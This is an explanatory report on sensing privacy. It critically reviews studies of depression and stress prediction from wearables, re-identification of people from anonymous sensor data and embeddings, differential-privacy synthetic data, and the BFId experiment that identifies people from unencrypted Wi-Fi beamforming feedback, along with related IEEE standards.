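*Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression* (2025) reviewed a decade of research and found only nine studies that tracked people with diagnosed depression for at least 12 weeks. Only one distinguished states such as relapse and recovery. *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety* (2026) found that, in the general population, phone data only modestly improved predictions based on people's initial symptom scores.

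HealthDay's *Smartwatches may soon predict a depression relapse* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from McMaster University in Canada. Researchers followed 93 adults and found that irregular sleep and wakefulness at night signalled a high risk of relapse weeks or even months ahead. This is plausible, since sleep was also the measure that worked best in Leiden. If irregular sleepers relapse more often, a clinic could use that to decide whom to call first, though it is harder to know when a particular patient is getting worse.

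### Detectors that recognize the study

By 2022, researchers had published many depression detectors with accuracies around 80%, usually tested on students from a single university. In *GLOBEM*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) rebuilt nine of these detectors and tested how well they identified students with at least mild depressive symptoms. They used four datasets collected from 534 students at two American universities in 2018 and 2019.

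The first test trained and tested each detector within a single dataset. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of depressed students a detector flags and the share of other students it does not flag, so random guessing gets 0.5. One detector's score fell from a published 0.855 to 0.572, and the best of the nine fell from 0.816 to 0.749. Part of the decline occurred because some datasets lacked inputs such as call logs.

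The second test was closer to what a company would face with new customers. Xu and colleagues trained the detectors on three datasets and tested how well they predicted week-by-week symptoms in the fourth. The best of the nine reached an AUC of 0.541, barely better than guessing. Methods that had improved image and language models' performance on unfamiliar data did no better. The team's new method reached 0.575, which they say is still far from good enough for real use. It reached 0.616 when trained on a group of students in one year and tested on the same students in the other.

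The data differ greatly between groups. A simple model trained on data from 50 students identified which of the four datasets a sample came from with 96.8% accuracy. Another, trained on ten samples per student, matched 87.4% of new samples to the right person out of 534. Differences between campuses and between individuals are large and easy to learn, while the signs of depression are faint by comparison, so a detector can do well in one study by learning patterns that don't hold anywhere else.

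This is a particular danger when healthy and ill participants come from different places. Hehlmann, Tutunji and colleagues (2026), in *Using wearable data to detect depression severity across clinical and non-clinical samples*, combined 187 students from the Leiden project with 95 patients who had come to a clinic for treatment. All wore the same model of Garmin watch. A model using two weeks of watch data identified people with a depression score of 10 or more with an AUC of 0.82 and an accuracy of 79%.

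The preprint, *Using Wearable Data to Detect Depression in a Cross-Population Study*, gives the numbers for each group:

| | Score of 10 or more | Score below 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (Netherlands) | 47 | 140 | 187 |
| Clinic patients (Germany) | 82 | 13 | 95 |

Someone who called every patient depressed and every student healthy, without looking at any watch data, would be right about 222 of the 282 people, which is also 79%. In the preprint's comparison, the AUC was 0.78 using only whether a person was a patient or a student, 0.82 using only watch data, and 0.85 using both. Adding the watch data therefore improved the prediction, but by much less than you would expect from the 0.82 alone.

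The watch data also contain clues about which group a participant belongs to. On average, participants with high depression scores woke at about 7:15, and the others at about 8:30. Early waking can be a symptom of depression. But most of the high scorers were clinic patients, who were older and mostly not students, and many of them may simply have had to get up for work. Hehlmann and colleagues acknowledge that their model may partly be telling the groups apart. Training it on one group and testing it on the other would help check this, but there were too few healthy patients and depressed students to do so properly.

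### Who is depressed, and when

SensorFM's depression result doesn't have this problem, because its participants came from one study. SensorFM is a far larger model than the Garmin one and used the same cut-off of 10, but its AUC was lower, at 0.726 compared with 0.82. The most likely reason is that SensorFM couldn't raise its score by distinguishing clinic participants from university participants.

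The result also only compares people with one another, because Narayanswamy and colleagues summarized each person's embeddings over all their days. Such a summary clearly shows habits like sleeping late or moving little, but it obscures a single bad week.

Two studies of the same 215 students at Dartmouth College suggest that even models that make weekly forecasts get much of their accuracy from knowing each student's usual level. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning*, used a week of phone data to predict which of four severity levels a student would report a week later. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.58, averaged over the four levels. Telling a model which student the data came from improved that score by more than 0.3. A student's identity contains no information about what changed that week, but it lets the model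 learn how that student usually feels.

In *From Detection to Forecasting*, Gala, Sprigler and colleagues found that adapting their models to each student helped very little. The models' inputs already included each student's questionnaire scores from the previous four weeks, which indicated the student's usual level, so adaptation had little to add. Their best accuracy, 77.7%, therefore doesn't show how accurate phone sensors would be alone.

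Detecting stress in the laboratory is also a within-person task, but it is easier than in daily life. *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (Simon and Chetouani, 2026) tested its method on recordings of 15 people in a laboratory study. In such data, a minute counts as stress if it falls within a task that the experimenters designed to be stressful, and the model has to separate that task from periods of rest or amusement. In Leiden, there was no schedule of tasks to show when students were stressed, and most of the stress they reported was mild.

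Current watches can therefore help somewhat to find people who are more likely to be depressed. They are much worse at detecting when a person's mood changes. Timing messages to someone's low moments, which a later section on persuasion covers, would require detecting those changes.

### If an employer or insurer believes the score

Employers are an obvious market for such scores. Researchers have already used Garmin watches to study stress in hospital nurses (*Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses*, 2026) and burnout in pediatricians and other clinicians (*Identifying Burnout in Pediatric Clinicians Using Wearable Biometric Data*, 2026). The nurses gave written consent, and the researchers removed identifying details before the analysis, but an employer who used the scores to manage staff would need to know whose they were.

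A hospital that compares one team's morning stress scores with another's evening scores could find a gap of about 20 points, based on the Leiden figures, even if both teams felt the same. It might then reorganize the wrong team or decide that its manager was doing badly. A nurse who is excited about a new post could get a high stress score and lose the post because of it.

A falsely low score could do more damage. An employee who says the workload is unbearable, or who claims sick pay for burnout, may have a watch record full of scores below 25. A manager or insurer who regards the watch as objective and the employee as biased will trust the scores over the employee's account. Fried rejects this view, saying "there's no such thing as objective data". The employee can see the scores but not how the algorithm calculated them, and has little other evidence beyond the account that the manager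 or insurer has already discounted.

Screening staff for depression would produce many false alarms. Suppose 7.2% of 1,000 employees are depressed. That is the share of American adults who had a depressive episode within a year, according to a report that Xu and colleagues cite, so the share at any one time would be lower. The Garmin preprint reports a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 73% for the watch-only model. These two figures may be swapped, since the preprint's sensitivity and specificity for group membership alone fit the numbers of participants only if they are swapped. As printed, the watch-only figures would mean that the model flagged about 310 employees, of whom 60 were depressed. With the figures swapped, it would flag about 210, of whom 53 were depressed. Either way, at least three out of four flags would be wrong, even before allowing for how much of the model's accuracy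 comes from differences between students and patients.

An insurer could profit from using a depression score like SensorFM's to set prices, even if many of its flags were wrong. But Garmin's stress score barely distinguishes people who feel stressed from people who don't, so an insurer who used it would be raising some customers' prices almost at random. The problem might go unnoticed for years, because few customers would know why their price had gone up.

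European Union law limits emotion recognition at work, as a later section explains. But an employer can treat a score as a measure of emotion without calling it that, and Garmin's defence that its score is purely physiological could make this easier.

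## Finding the person behind an anonymous wearable recording

A recording still reflects the wearer's body and habits after the name is removed, which is why a simple model could tell apart the students in Xu and colleagues' study. Re-identification deliberately uses this information to link an unnamed recording to a person, or to another recording of the same person.

### Joining a name to a diagnosis

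To identify the person behind an anonymous pulse trace, however distinctive it is, someone needs a second recording of that person labeled with their name, and a way to measure how similar the two recordings are.

*Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (Na, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical case in which an employer could identify people in anonymous health data. A health plan tracks patients' activity during a weight-loss course and stores the data with their medical records. It removes the names and shares the file with an employer whose staff wear trackers in return for cheaper insurance. The employer therefore already has names, demographic facts and activity data for some of the same people. Software compares the two files, and each correct match links a name in the employer's file to a diagnosis in the health plan's.

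Someone can also start with a named person's recording and search anonymous datasets for a match. Saleheen, Ullah and colleagues (2021), in *WristPrint*, imagine an insurer that collects movement data to reward healthy customers. The insurer could look for those customers in public research datasets that record volunteers' smoking, pain or drug use. According to Lange, Schreieder and colleagues, in *Slice it up*, the named recording could also come from a public post on a fitness app, a breached cloud account or a stolen watch.

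A matching algorithm can sometimes single out a person's record without revealing their name. Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), in *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy*, call this "pseudo-reidentification". They think outsiders are unlikely to learn the name, because usually only the original researchers hold the identifiers. But a leak years later could reveal the names, and people can't change their heartbeat or gait as they would a stolen password. A later section covers when the law treats such data as anonymous.

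### What 72 studies found

A 2023 systematic review in *The Lancet Digital Health* covered research up to April 2022 and included 72 of the 11,407 studies screened. It excluded location data, fingerprints and iris scans, whose risks are obvious, and focused on signals that most people would consider harmless. Seventeen studies used brain-signal headsets, 15 used motion sensors and eight used electrical recordings of the heart. Only four used optical pulse sensors, although most smartwatches have one.

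Of the 57 studies that reported the share of correct identifications, 53 reported between 86% and 100%. The recordings often lasted only one second to five minutes. In one study, ten seconds of movement data from a wristband was enough to identify all 30 participants.

These figures are less alarming than they look. The review included only studies that demonstrated identification, so it can't show how often attempts fail. All but four studies had fewer than 100 participants, and the largest had 421. Every study also tested closed-set identification, meaning it started with a complete list of participants, which an outsider with an anonymous file would rarely have.

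Another weakness is that most studies collected all their data in one session or in sessions close together, so they provide little evidence about whether a recording from this year would match one from five years ago. One exception identified firefighters from single heartbeats almost perfectly, up to six months after the first recording, but it included only five people. The reviewers want researchers to keep sharing wearable data, but more carefully.

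### A national survey and a laboratory

Na and colleagues tested their scenario on far more people than most of those studies, with much coarser data. They used records from 4,720 adults who wore a motion sensor on a belt for a week as part of NHANES, a US health survey. They added up each person's movement over 20-minute periods, trained a model on the data from Monday to Wednesday, and tested whether it could match the Thursday and Friday records to the same people.

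| What the model used | Adults matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Movement only | 6% |
| Movement, age and sex | 32% |
| Six demographic facts only | 81% |
| Six demographic facts and movement | 95% |

The six facts were age, sex, education, household income, ethnicity and country of birth. They contributed most to identifying people, and movement then separated people who had the same combination of facts. Movement alone still identified 6% of the 4,720 people, or about 280, while random guessing would identify about one.

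The model matched 95% under conditions that an employer would rarely have. Both halves of the data contained the same demographic facts, whereas an employer's record of someone's household income could easily differ from a health plan's. Both halves also came from the same week, so anyone who worked nights that week did so in both. Making the movement data coarser barely protected people who had also disclosed all six facts. The model still matched 87% using those facts and daily movement totals, but only 0.2% using the daily totals alone.

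Lange and colleagues tested the opposite extreme, with 15 people and detailed signals. The volunteers had worn a research wristband in a laboratory for about 36 minutes while it recorded pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement. The researchers cut a 16-second sample out of each recording and matched every sample to the right person. Their method needs no training. It divides every recording into slices as long as the sample, stretches or compresses them in time to find the best fit, and picks the person with the closest slice.

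This is weaker evidence than a perfect score suggests. The sample and the target came from the same recording, and the researchers discarded only about 16 seconds on either side of the cut. They also downsampled the signals a thousandfold, leaving one value per signal for every 16 seconds, which is too few to capture the shape of a heartbeat. Skin temperature alone was enough to find the right person 99.6% of the time. Because it drifts slowly, the method was probably matching the state of someone's skin at two nearby moments. The test doesn't show that the method would recognize the same person the next day.

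Lange and colleagues also report perfect matching among 10,000 synthetic people, using samples of about nine minutes. A model generated these people from the original 15 volunteers, and the samples again came from the recordings being searched. The researchers argue that the synthetic people resemble one another more than real people do, which should make matching harder. But they concede that 15 volunteers provide limited variety, and synthetic recordings can't show how real people change from one day to the next.

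### When the person may not be on the list

Someone searching an anonymous dataset often won't know whether the target is in it. Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built Sensori, allowed for this in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*. They used electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) of 109 people from public datasets. Their network gives each known person a probability of being the source of a recording. If the highest probability falls below a cut-off, the software labels the recording "unknown".

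The headline accuracy is 85%, but it was 74% in the scenario the researchers call realistic, in which the attacker doesn't know who is in the dataset. At the best cut-off, the software wrongly matched 15.6% of strangers to someone on the list, and at a looser cut-off it wrongly matched 40.5%. An insurer that acted on a false match could harm a customer by recording them as having another person's heart disease.

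The recordings came from five datasets with different equipment and patients. One contained only people with heart failure, and another only people with irregular heartbeats. A network that identified a recording's dataset would already have narrowed 109 people down to between seven and 47. The researchers drew the attacker's data from the same public datasets, so the test doesn't show how well a heart trace from someone's watch would match one from a hospital.

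### Does an embedding hide the person?

In two studies from 2026, embeddings often identified the person recorded, even though they are only lists of unlabelled numbers. A company that deletes its recordings and keeps only the embeddings may therefore still hold data that identifies people.

In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, Tai (2026) ran the brain signals of 20 volunteers through three foundation models. To identify people, the software averaged each known person's embeddings and assigned every new embedding to the nearest average. This was right 95% of the time with one model, 76% with another and 47% with the third, compared with 5% for guessing. On a sleep dataset with 13 people, it was right 20% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. The method works only for people whose embeddings the attacker already has, and Tai makes no claim about identifying anyone else.

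An attacker could also use the embeddings to partly recover the strength of a volunteer's brain rhythms at different frequencies, with a decoder trained only on other volunteers. Adding noise to the embeddings made people harder to identify, but the rhythms remained partly readable. A decoder built for one model's embeddings still worked to some extent on another's after a simple conversion, so changing the model doesn't solve the problem. Tai doesn't infer a diagnosis from the rhythms, which are not a diagnosis in themselves.

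Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026), in *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, tested whether people could be identified from the data at each stage of an eye tracker. They used headset images of 36 people's eyes and simulated a lensless camera, whose images are unrecognizable to a human viewer. At each stage, they trained a classifier on 75 frames per person and tested it on another 25.

| What the attacker sees | People identified correctly |
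|---|---|
| Eye image | 97.7% |
| Simulated lensless image | 96.7% |
| Embedding of 192 numbers | 94.3% |
| The same embedding reduced to 8 numbers | 93.2% |
| Exact gaze direction | 72.6% |
| Gaze direction rounded to one of 128 zones | 38.1% |
| Guessing | 2.8% |

Scrambling the image and shrinking the embedding did almost nothing to hide the wearer's identity. Rounding the gaze direction helped much more and raised the average error only from 7.14 to 7.43 degrees. A headset that kept the exact direction on the device and sent apps only the rounded one would reveal much less about who was wearing it.

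What the classifier recognized is less clear. Six simple numbers describing the picture's brightness and the eye's position in it identified people 95.5% of the time. Brightness and position both depend partly on the lighting and on how the headset sat that day. When the researchers subtracted the influence of these six numbers from the lensless images, accuracy was still 95.1%, so the images contain other clues. The dataset doesn't include a second session for each person, so those clues may also be specific to the session. Vimalkanth and Mitra warn that a match within one session doesn't establish a lasting signature. Accuracy fell to 91.5% when they left the widest gap between training and test frames, even though both came from the same sequence.

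For some purposes, a match within one session is enough. Two apps that received anonymous data from the same headset at the same time could match the data to work out that they had the same user.

### One false match in a thousand

Results from lists of 20 or 36 people say little about a national dataset. If a matcher has a fixed error rate per comparison, then for each search:

expected false matches = false-match rate × (people in the group − 1)

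Suppose a matcher makes one false match per 1,000 comparisons. In a group of 161 people, it produces 160 × 0.001 = 0.16 false matches per search, so a single match is probably the right person. In a group of a million, it produces about 1,000 false matches, too many to tell which match is the right person.

A few ordinary facts about a person can undo this protection. In the example below, half of the group share the person's sex, one in 80 share their year of birth and one in 40 share their home district, and these facts are independent.

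| What the searcher knows | People left | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| The recording only | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Also sex | 500,000 | 500 |
| Also year of birth | 6,250 | 6 |
| Also home district | 156 | 0.16 |

Three facts have made a million people as easy to search as the group of 161. Dates also narrow the search. If a study collected its recordings evenly over a year, knowing the week someone took part would make the group about 50 times smaller. Hallaj and colleagues note that some such details can remain in a file after the standard American procedure for removing identifiers.

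In *WristPrint*, Saleheen and colleagues recorded the wrist movements of 353 employees in various industries over ten weeks of ordinary life. With an hour of data, their model identified 94% of the people in the database and wrongly matched at most 1.75% of those who weren't in it. People were easiest to identify when they were exercising and hardest when they were still.

The 1.75% rate applies to a search of the whole database, not to a single comparison. The database held fewer than 353 people, so the rate per comparison is at least about one false match in 20,000. One in 20,000 is 20 times lower than the rate in the example above, but at that rate a search among a million people would still produce about 50 false matches.

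Even in a small database, most matches can be wrong if few of the people searched for are in it. Suppose an employer looks for 10,000 employees in a research dataset that includes 100 of them. At *WristPrint*'s rates, the search would find 94 of the 100 and wrongly match about 173 of the other 9,900. Only about a third of the matches would be correct, and the employer couldn't tell which ones from the matches alone.

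Some matchers can still identify people in a large group. The *Lancet Digital Health* review cites a study that used hospital heart recordings and other health records from 40,000 patients and identified 94.6% correctly. A matcher that made one false match per 1,000 comparisons would have produced about 40 false matches for each patient, so the study's matcher must have been far more precise. Hospital electrocardiograms record the heart from 12 angles, while a watch typically records it from one.

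### Publishing invented people instead

One defence is to publish synthetic data, artificial records with the same overall patterns as the real ones. This alone doesn't guarantee privacy, since a generator can reproduce a real person's record almost exactly. Differential privacy adds a mathematical limit on how much any one person can affect what comes out:

P(output, with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(output, without the person's data)

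The limit applies to every possible output. A small ε (epsilon) means strong protection, because the published data would look much the same whether or not the person had taken part. The generator achieves this by adding random noise, which also makes the real patterns in the data harder to detect.

Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues (2025), in *Aim High, Stay Private*, tried this on a study of about 600 students who wore Oura rings, which track sleep and heart rate, and answered weekly surveys. They first showed why the original data needed protection by linking four rows in the ring data to rows in the survey data using only the week, the stress score and the approximate hours of sleep. They then generated synthetic versions at different values of ε and repeated two analyses, one predicting stress from survey answers and the other estimating how a student's stress score changed with an extra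 hour of sleep.

| Data | e^ε | Variation in stress explained | Stress points per extra hour of sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no limit | 71% | −0.90 |
| ε = 10 | about 22,000 | 69% | −0.21 |
| ε = 5 | 148 | 68% | −0.32 |
| ε = 1 | 2.7 | 39% | +0.13 |

The researchers recommend ε = 5 as a compromise. Predictions of stress are almost as accurate at that level, but the estimated effect of sleep shrinks by about two thirds. At ε = 1, the estimate changes sign, so a scientist who trusted the synthetic data would conclude that students are more stressed when they sleep more. The synthetic data may be good enough for developing software or exploring ideas, but anyone who wants to publish a finding should check it against the original data.

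The guarantee at ε = 5 is also fairly loose. If an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain student took part, the synthetic data could raise that estimate to 60% in the worst case the formula allows. Real attacks may be much less effective. Ghasemizade and colleagues tested one at ε = 10, where the formal protection is weaker still, and it did little or no better than guessing. However, they tried it on only eight records, and a better attack might succeed.

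Their method produces tables of numbers such as hours of sleep and average heart rate, so it would be no use to someone who needs the raw signal, for example to train a model like Sensori. Lange and colleagues added noise directly to their wristband signals. A moderate amount cut correct matches among the 15 people from 100% to 25%, or to 42% if the attacker chose the best sensors. Guessing would get 7%. The same noise lowered a stress detector's F1 score from 0.88 to 0.71.

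The other approach is to keep the data intact and restrict who can use it, as UK Biobank does. Some American projects let researchers analyse the data only inside a secure system, where they can't take a copy. Hallaj and colleagues consider this perhaps the safest option, though it is slower and can exclude people without the backing of a trusted institution. When data can be downloaded openly, volunteers who change their minds can't recall the copies strangers already have. None of these measures protects wearers from a watch company that keeps their names and recordings in the same account.

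## Recognising people by ordinary Wi-Fi: the BFId experiment

Wi-Fi is harder to avoid than a watch, which people can take off, because it can record people who carry no device. In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) used radio signals to identify which of 161 people was walking past a router, with 99.5% accuracy. The same model was right less than 5% of the time on signals from devices in other positions.

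### How a walking body changes the signal

Part of a Wi-Fi signal travels straight from the router to a laptop, and part bounces off walls, furniture and people first. The parts arrive at slightly different times, so they reinforce each other at some frequencies and partly cancel at others. A person walking through the room changes this pattern by blocking some paths and creating new ones, and it keeps shifting as their arms and legs swing. Height, build, stride and pace all affect the pattern, so it could plausibly differ between people.

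Wi-Fi devices have to measure this distortion anyway, in order to correct for it. At each frequency:

received signal = H × sent signal + noise

H describes how much the signal weakened on the way and how far its waves shifted. The values of H for all frequencies and antennas make up the channel state information, or CSI. Researchers have used CSI to identify people since at least 2016, but fewer than 6% of the Wi-Fi devices in use allow anyone to extract it.

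Beamforming created a second source. Since Wi-Fi 5, a router with several antennas can concentrate its signal in the direction of a particular laptop or phone, which makes the connection faster. To aim properly, the router needs to know how its signal arrives, and only the laptop can measure that. The router therefore sends a known test signal at regular intervals. The laptop measures H at each frequency and splits it into three parts:

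H = U Σ V†

V describes which combinations of the router's antennas reach the laptop best, Σ describes how strong each combination is, and U describes the laptop's own antennas. The router mainly needs V, so the laptop converts the useful part of V into a set of angles, rounds them and sends them back as beamforming feedback. *Path to Diversity* (2026) explains that this feedback leaves out some of the detail in CSI, including the amplitudes. But a person who changes H also changes V, so the feedback still contains some information about whoever is in the room.

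The laptop sends the report unencrypted, even on a network with a password, so an ordinary Wi-Fi device within range can receive it without joining the network. A single listener can collect reports from every device on the network, and each device's reports describe a different path through the room. With CSI, a listener can measure only the path between the router and itself. More than half of the devices in use supported beamforming feedback in 2023.

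### Forty walks each

In November 2024, Todt and colleagues recruited 197 people from a student panel in Karlsruhe. Their average age was 23, and each received €15 for a visit of up to an hour. They walked back and forth past a router while devices in four positions exchanged data with it. The first position faced along the walking path, the second and third faced across it at different heights, and the fourth was in a neighbouring room. Each person did 40 normal walks, then 20 with a backpack, 20 with a crate of bottles, 20 through a turnstile and 20 at a faster pace. Technical faults left usable beamforming data for only 161 people and usable CSI for 170.

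Each walk lasted about four seconds and produced about 40 beamforming reports, each with 740 numbers. The researchers fed these into a plain neural network that reads a sequence step by step. They barely cleaned the data, because they wanted to know what an attacker without radio expertise could achieve. They trained the network on 80% of the normal walks, about 32 per person, and tested it on the rest. On average, it misidentified about six of the roughly 1,260 test walks.

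| Test | Beamforming feedback | CSI |
|---|---|---|
| Normal walks, 80% used for training | 99.5% | 82.4% |
| Normal walks, 20% used for training | over 90% | about 28% |
| Trained at the first position, tested at the other three | below 5% | below 5% |
| Guessing | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The second row comes from an appendix on other ways of splitting the data. Training on eight walks per person, about half a minute of walking, was enough for the model to identify people from most of their remaining 32 walks. The appendix varies only the amount of training data, though, and all of a person's walks still came from the same visit.

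Todt and colleagues had expected CSI to do better, since a laptop calculates its beamforming report from CSI and discards part of it. They suggest that the compression removes noise. Their CSI readings were also less detailed, with 212 numbers each. They came so quickly that an average walk contained 1,241, and the network may have lost information from the early ones by the end. Accuracy rose slightly when the researchers removed about half the readings. A network that an earlier team had designed for CSI also beat 82.4% on the same recordings and came close to the beamforming result. The gap between the two signals therefore probably comes more from the plain network than from how much each signal reveals.

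The researchers then tested the model on the other walking styles without retraining it. Accuracy with CSI fell to between 50% and 60% for people carrying a backpack or a crate, and to around 10% for fast walking and the turnstile. They report that identification with beamforming feedback remained reliable for all four styles, with somewhat lower accuracy for fast walking and the turnstile.

This result is impressive, but it is unclear what the model recognizes. Hurrying changes how the legs move, so if the model can still identify someone who is hurrying, it may rely partly on something other than gait, such as body shape or even clothing. Todt and colleagues say that nobody yet understands exactly how a person's gait affects the reports.

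### An empty room and a different antenna

The researchers were suspicious of an accuracy as high as 99.5%. Each participant came at a different time, so the model might have learned to recognize the state of the room or equipment at that time instead of the person.

To check whether the model had learned to recognise the session rather than the person, the researchers tested it on 45-second recordings of the empty room from before each visit. Most of these recordings fell between two participants, so they gave the model two guesses at who had been there. If it had learned to recognise the session, it should often have named the person before or after. It did so 2.34% of the time, which is no better than chance, since two random guesses would include at least one of those two people about 2.5% of the time.

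This is good evidence that the model depends on a person being in the room, but it doesn't rule out clues from what that person wore or carried, such as shoes, a jacket or a phone in a pocket. The participants presumably had the same things on them for every walk, so the study can't separate the effect of their bodies from the effect of those items.

The attack was much less accurate when the model was tested at a different position from the one it was trained on. A model trained on the first position scored below 5% on each of the others. The second and third positions were at the same place but at different heights, and even there, training on one and testing on the other gave only a little over 25% in the better direction. Todt and colleagues had predicted this. The model learns how someone disturbs one path between a router and a device, and the same body disturbs another path differently.

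News coverage missed this point. Dumé (2025), in *Is your WiFi spying on you?*, reports nearly 100% accuracy "regardless of the recording angle". Most readers would take this to mean that one model works from every angle, which is false. The claim is roughly true only if the attacker trains a new model for each angle.

An attacker would want a device that stays in place, such as a television, a printer or a card terminal, because moving it would probably make the model useless until the attacker had collected new training walks. Customers' laptops and phones would be much less useful, since they rarely stay in one place for long.

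### What would have to hold in a café

Todt and colleagues imagine an attacker who records people passing a café, without needing their names at first. If someone's phone reveals an identifier on Monday, the attacker can use it to label the recording of that walk, then recognize the same person on Friday when the phone is at home. This could expose a protester who left their phone behind on purpose, a danger discussed in a later section on government access.

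The experiment doesn't show that this would work, because the Friday walk would come days after the training data and nobody in the study came back on another day. Todt and colleagues leave open questions including long-term stability and the effects of moving objects and other Wi-Fi networks. They also asked participants not to wear baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heels. This made gait easier to record but also made people look more alike, so it isn't clear whether it helped or hurt identification.

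Participants were mostly in their early twenties, and people of similar age may be harder to tell apart than a mixed crowd. But identifying people in a crowd could be harder in other ways, because some have pushchairs, walking sticks or dogs, and several people may cross the signal at once. The researchers also generated heavy network traffic to get as many reports as possible.

A more basic problem is that the experiment tested closed-set identification, so the network would match any stranger to one of the 161 people it was trained to recognise. In a café, strangers would far outnumber known targets, so the false-match rate would matter most, and the 99.5% figure doesn't measure it.

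This weakness is common in the field. Braga, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared 16 systems that use CSI, mostly to recognize people or their movements. Ten had no reported rates of false acceptance or false rejection, and the reviewers found little testing across different environments. Averages can also hide large differences between people. In the reviewers' own test, 20 people held a hand just above an antenna. One classifier had an average error rate of 0.14%, but it needed an extreme cut-off for 14 of the 20, which made its decisions about some of them fragile.

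BFId is still stronger evidence than most of what came before. Of the two dozen earlier systems that Todt and colleagues list, only one was tested on more than 50 people, and it was 80% accurate with 100. *Person Re-identification in 3D Space* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports 85.3% accuracy with 28 people in various indoor settings. The Karlsruhe team also rebuilt three earlier systems and ran them on its own CSI recordings, with the same number of people as in the original studies. One matched its published accuracy. The other two, both published at 88.9%, reached 80.3% with 15 people and about 69% with six.

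Other researchers can check the analysis by requesting the Karlsruhe recordings, which 181 of the participants agreed to share. They would need new recordings to test whether the model recognizes the same people a month later.

### Presence, breathing and posture

Simpler inferences may matter more, because they don't require a list of known people. A burglar, for example, mainly wants to know whether anyone is home. *Lend Me Your Beam* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents LeakyBeam, an attack that detects this through walls using unencrypted beamforming reports.

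Breathing moves the chest by a few millimetres, which is enough to disturb a radio signal slightly. *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites several systems that track breathing from beamforming reports, including one that does this for more than one person at a time. It also cites an attack that infers what someone types, including passwords.

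Their own system, BeamLens, estimates what a person is doing and how the body is positioned. Eight volunteers did 12 exercises, such as squats and side kicks, in two laboratories and a corridor. A camera supplied the correct answers for training and testing. The baselines are worth reading closely:

| Task | Same answer every time | Untrained network, trained head | BeamLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 12 activities (accuracy) | 10.7% | 82.3% | 90.2% |
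| Position of 17 joints (average error) | 12.9 cm | 10.7 cm | 8.6 cm |
| Outline of the body (overlap with the camera's outline) | 65.6% | 66.6% | 70.6% |

The activity result is good, though a network with random weights achieves most of that performance once it has a trained prediction head. The outline result is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that ignored the Wi-Fi signal and always drew the same average outline would score 65.6%, only five percentage points lower. BeamLens recovers some outstretched arms and kicking legs, but it falls far short of a camera that could see through walls.

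The setup was also more elaborate than a normal home network. Zhang and colleagues used two routers, spread out their antennas and placed each volunteer between the two links. The volunteers and rooms in these tests also appeared in the training data.

Radar sensors work on a similar principle, but they send out their own signal and measure the echo, so they don't need a Wi-Fi network or anyone's laptop. Since 2021, Google has sold a bedside display with a small radar that tracks movement and breathing during sleep. A sensor like this can't easily identify whose breathing it is recording, so a partner's or guest's data may end up in the owner's sleep records.

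### Sensing becomes a standard feature

All of these systems use signals designed for communication. The 802.11bf amendment, which the IEEE 802.11 working group published on 26 September 2025, makes sensing a purpose of the Wi-Fi standard in its own right. Ropitault, Blandino and colleagues, in *IEEE 802.11bf*, give presence detection and environment monitoring as examples of its uses. The amendment applies to bands between 1 and 7.125 GHz, which include those of ordinary home Wi-Fi, and to bands above 45 GHz, according to IEEE (2025). Waves at the higher frequencies are only a few millimetres long, which makes them suitable for detecting small movements.

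Todt and colleagues say 802.11bf lacks any privacy protections and want it to either include some or abandon beamforming. Their paper calls the standard "planned", but 802.11bf had already been published when they presented the paper in October 2025. The people drafting the standard knew of the risk by 2022, when *An Overview on IEEE 802.11bf* described discussions about outsiders who might intercept the measurement reports or analyse the sensing signals directly.

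Some home internet customers can already use their Wi-Fi as a motion detector. In 2025 the American provider Comcast offered WiFi Motion, a feature that alerts customers when something moves between the router and devices they have chosen. Its terms at the time allowed Comcast to disclose this information in connection with law enforcement investigations without further notice to the customer. The feature doesn't identify people, but in a small household the time of day is often enough to work out who was moving. Only the account holder accepts the terms, although the sensor also records the movements of children, guests and cleaners.

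### Encryption, noise and fewer reports

The obvious remedy is to encrypt the beamforming reports. Todt and colleagues note that this would require a change to the Wi-Fi standard, and work on such a change had begun years before their experiment. *Proposed spec texts for protected version of unicast management frames* (Huang, Alexander and colleagues, 2022) cites an agreed requirement for an optional protected version of the reports. That requirement was part of a separate privacy amendment, 802.11bi, which IEEE 802.11 published on 23 October 2026. In *11bi D1.0 editorial comments* (Huang, 2025), the amendment's technical editor lists encryption of beamforming reports and CSI among its features.

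The amendment has a broader purpose than stopping BFId. IEEE 802.11 concedes in its *IEEE P802.11-Task Group BI (EPP) Meeting Update* that complying with the existing standard "does not sufficiently protect users from user tracking". *Wi-Fi* (2025) explains that much of the work concerns the identifying details that phones reveal when they join a network. This work mainly protects the devices' owners. A passer-by without a phone benefits only if other people's devices encrypt their reports.

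That may take a long time. Under a January 2025 draft, a device would keep sending unprotected reports unless both it and the router supported the feature. In *TX Capablities of Robust Beamforming*, Kneckt and Sun (2025), two Apple engineers, point out that in one mode a device has to send its report almost immediately after the test signal, which leaves hardly any time to encrypt it. They proposed letting manufacturers support encryption only in the mode that allows more time. If the published amendment works as these drafts describe, a single old device, such as a printer, could undo much of the benefit, because BFId needed only one device's reports to reach 99.5% accuracy.

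Encryption also doesn't protect people from whoever runs the network. The router has to decrypt the reports to aim its signal, so a café owner, landlord or internet provider with access to the router could still analyse them. An outsider with suitable hardware could instead measure CSI from the router's own transmissions, and the Karlsruhe results suggest that this can work almost as well.

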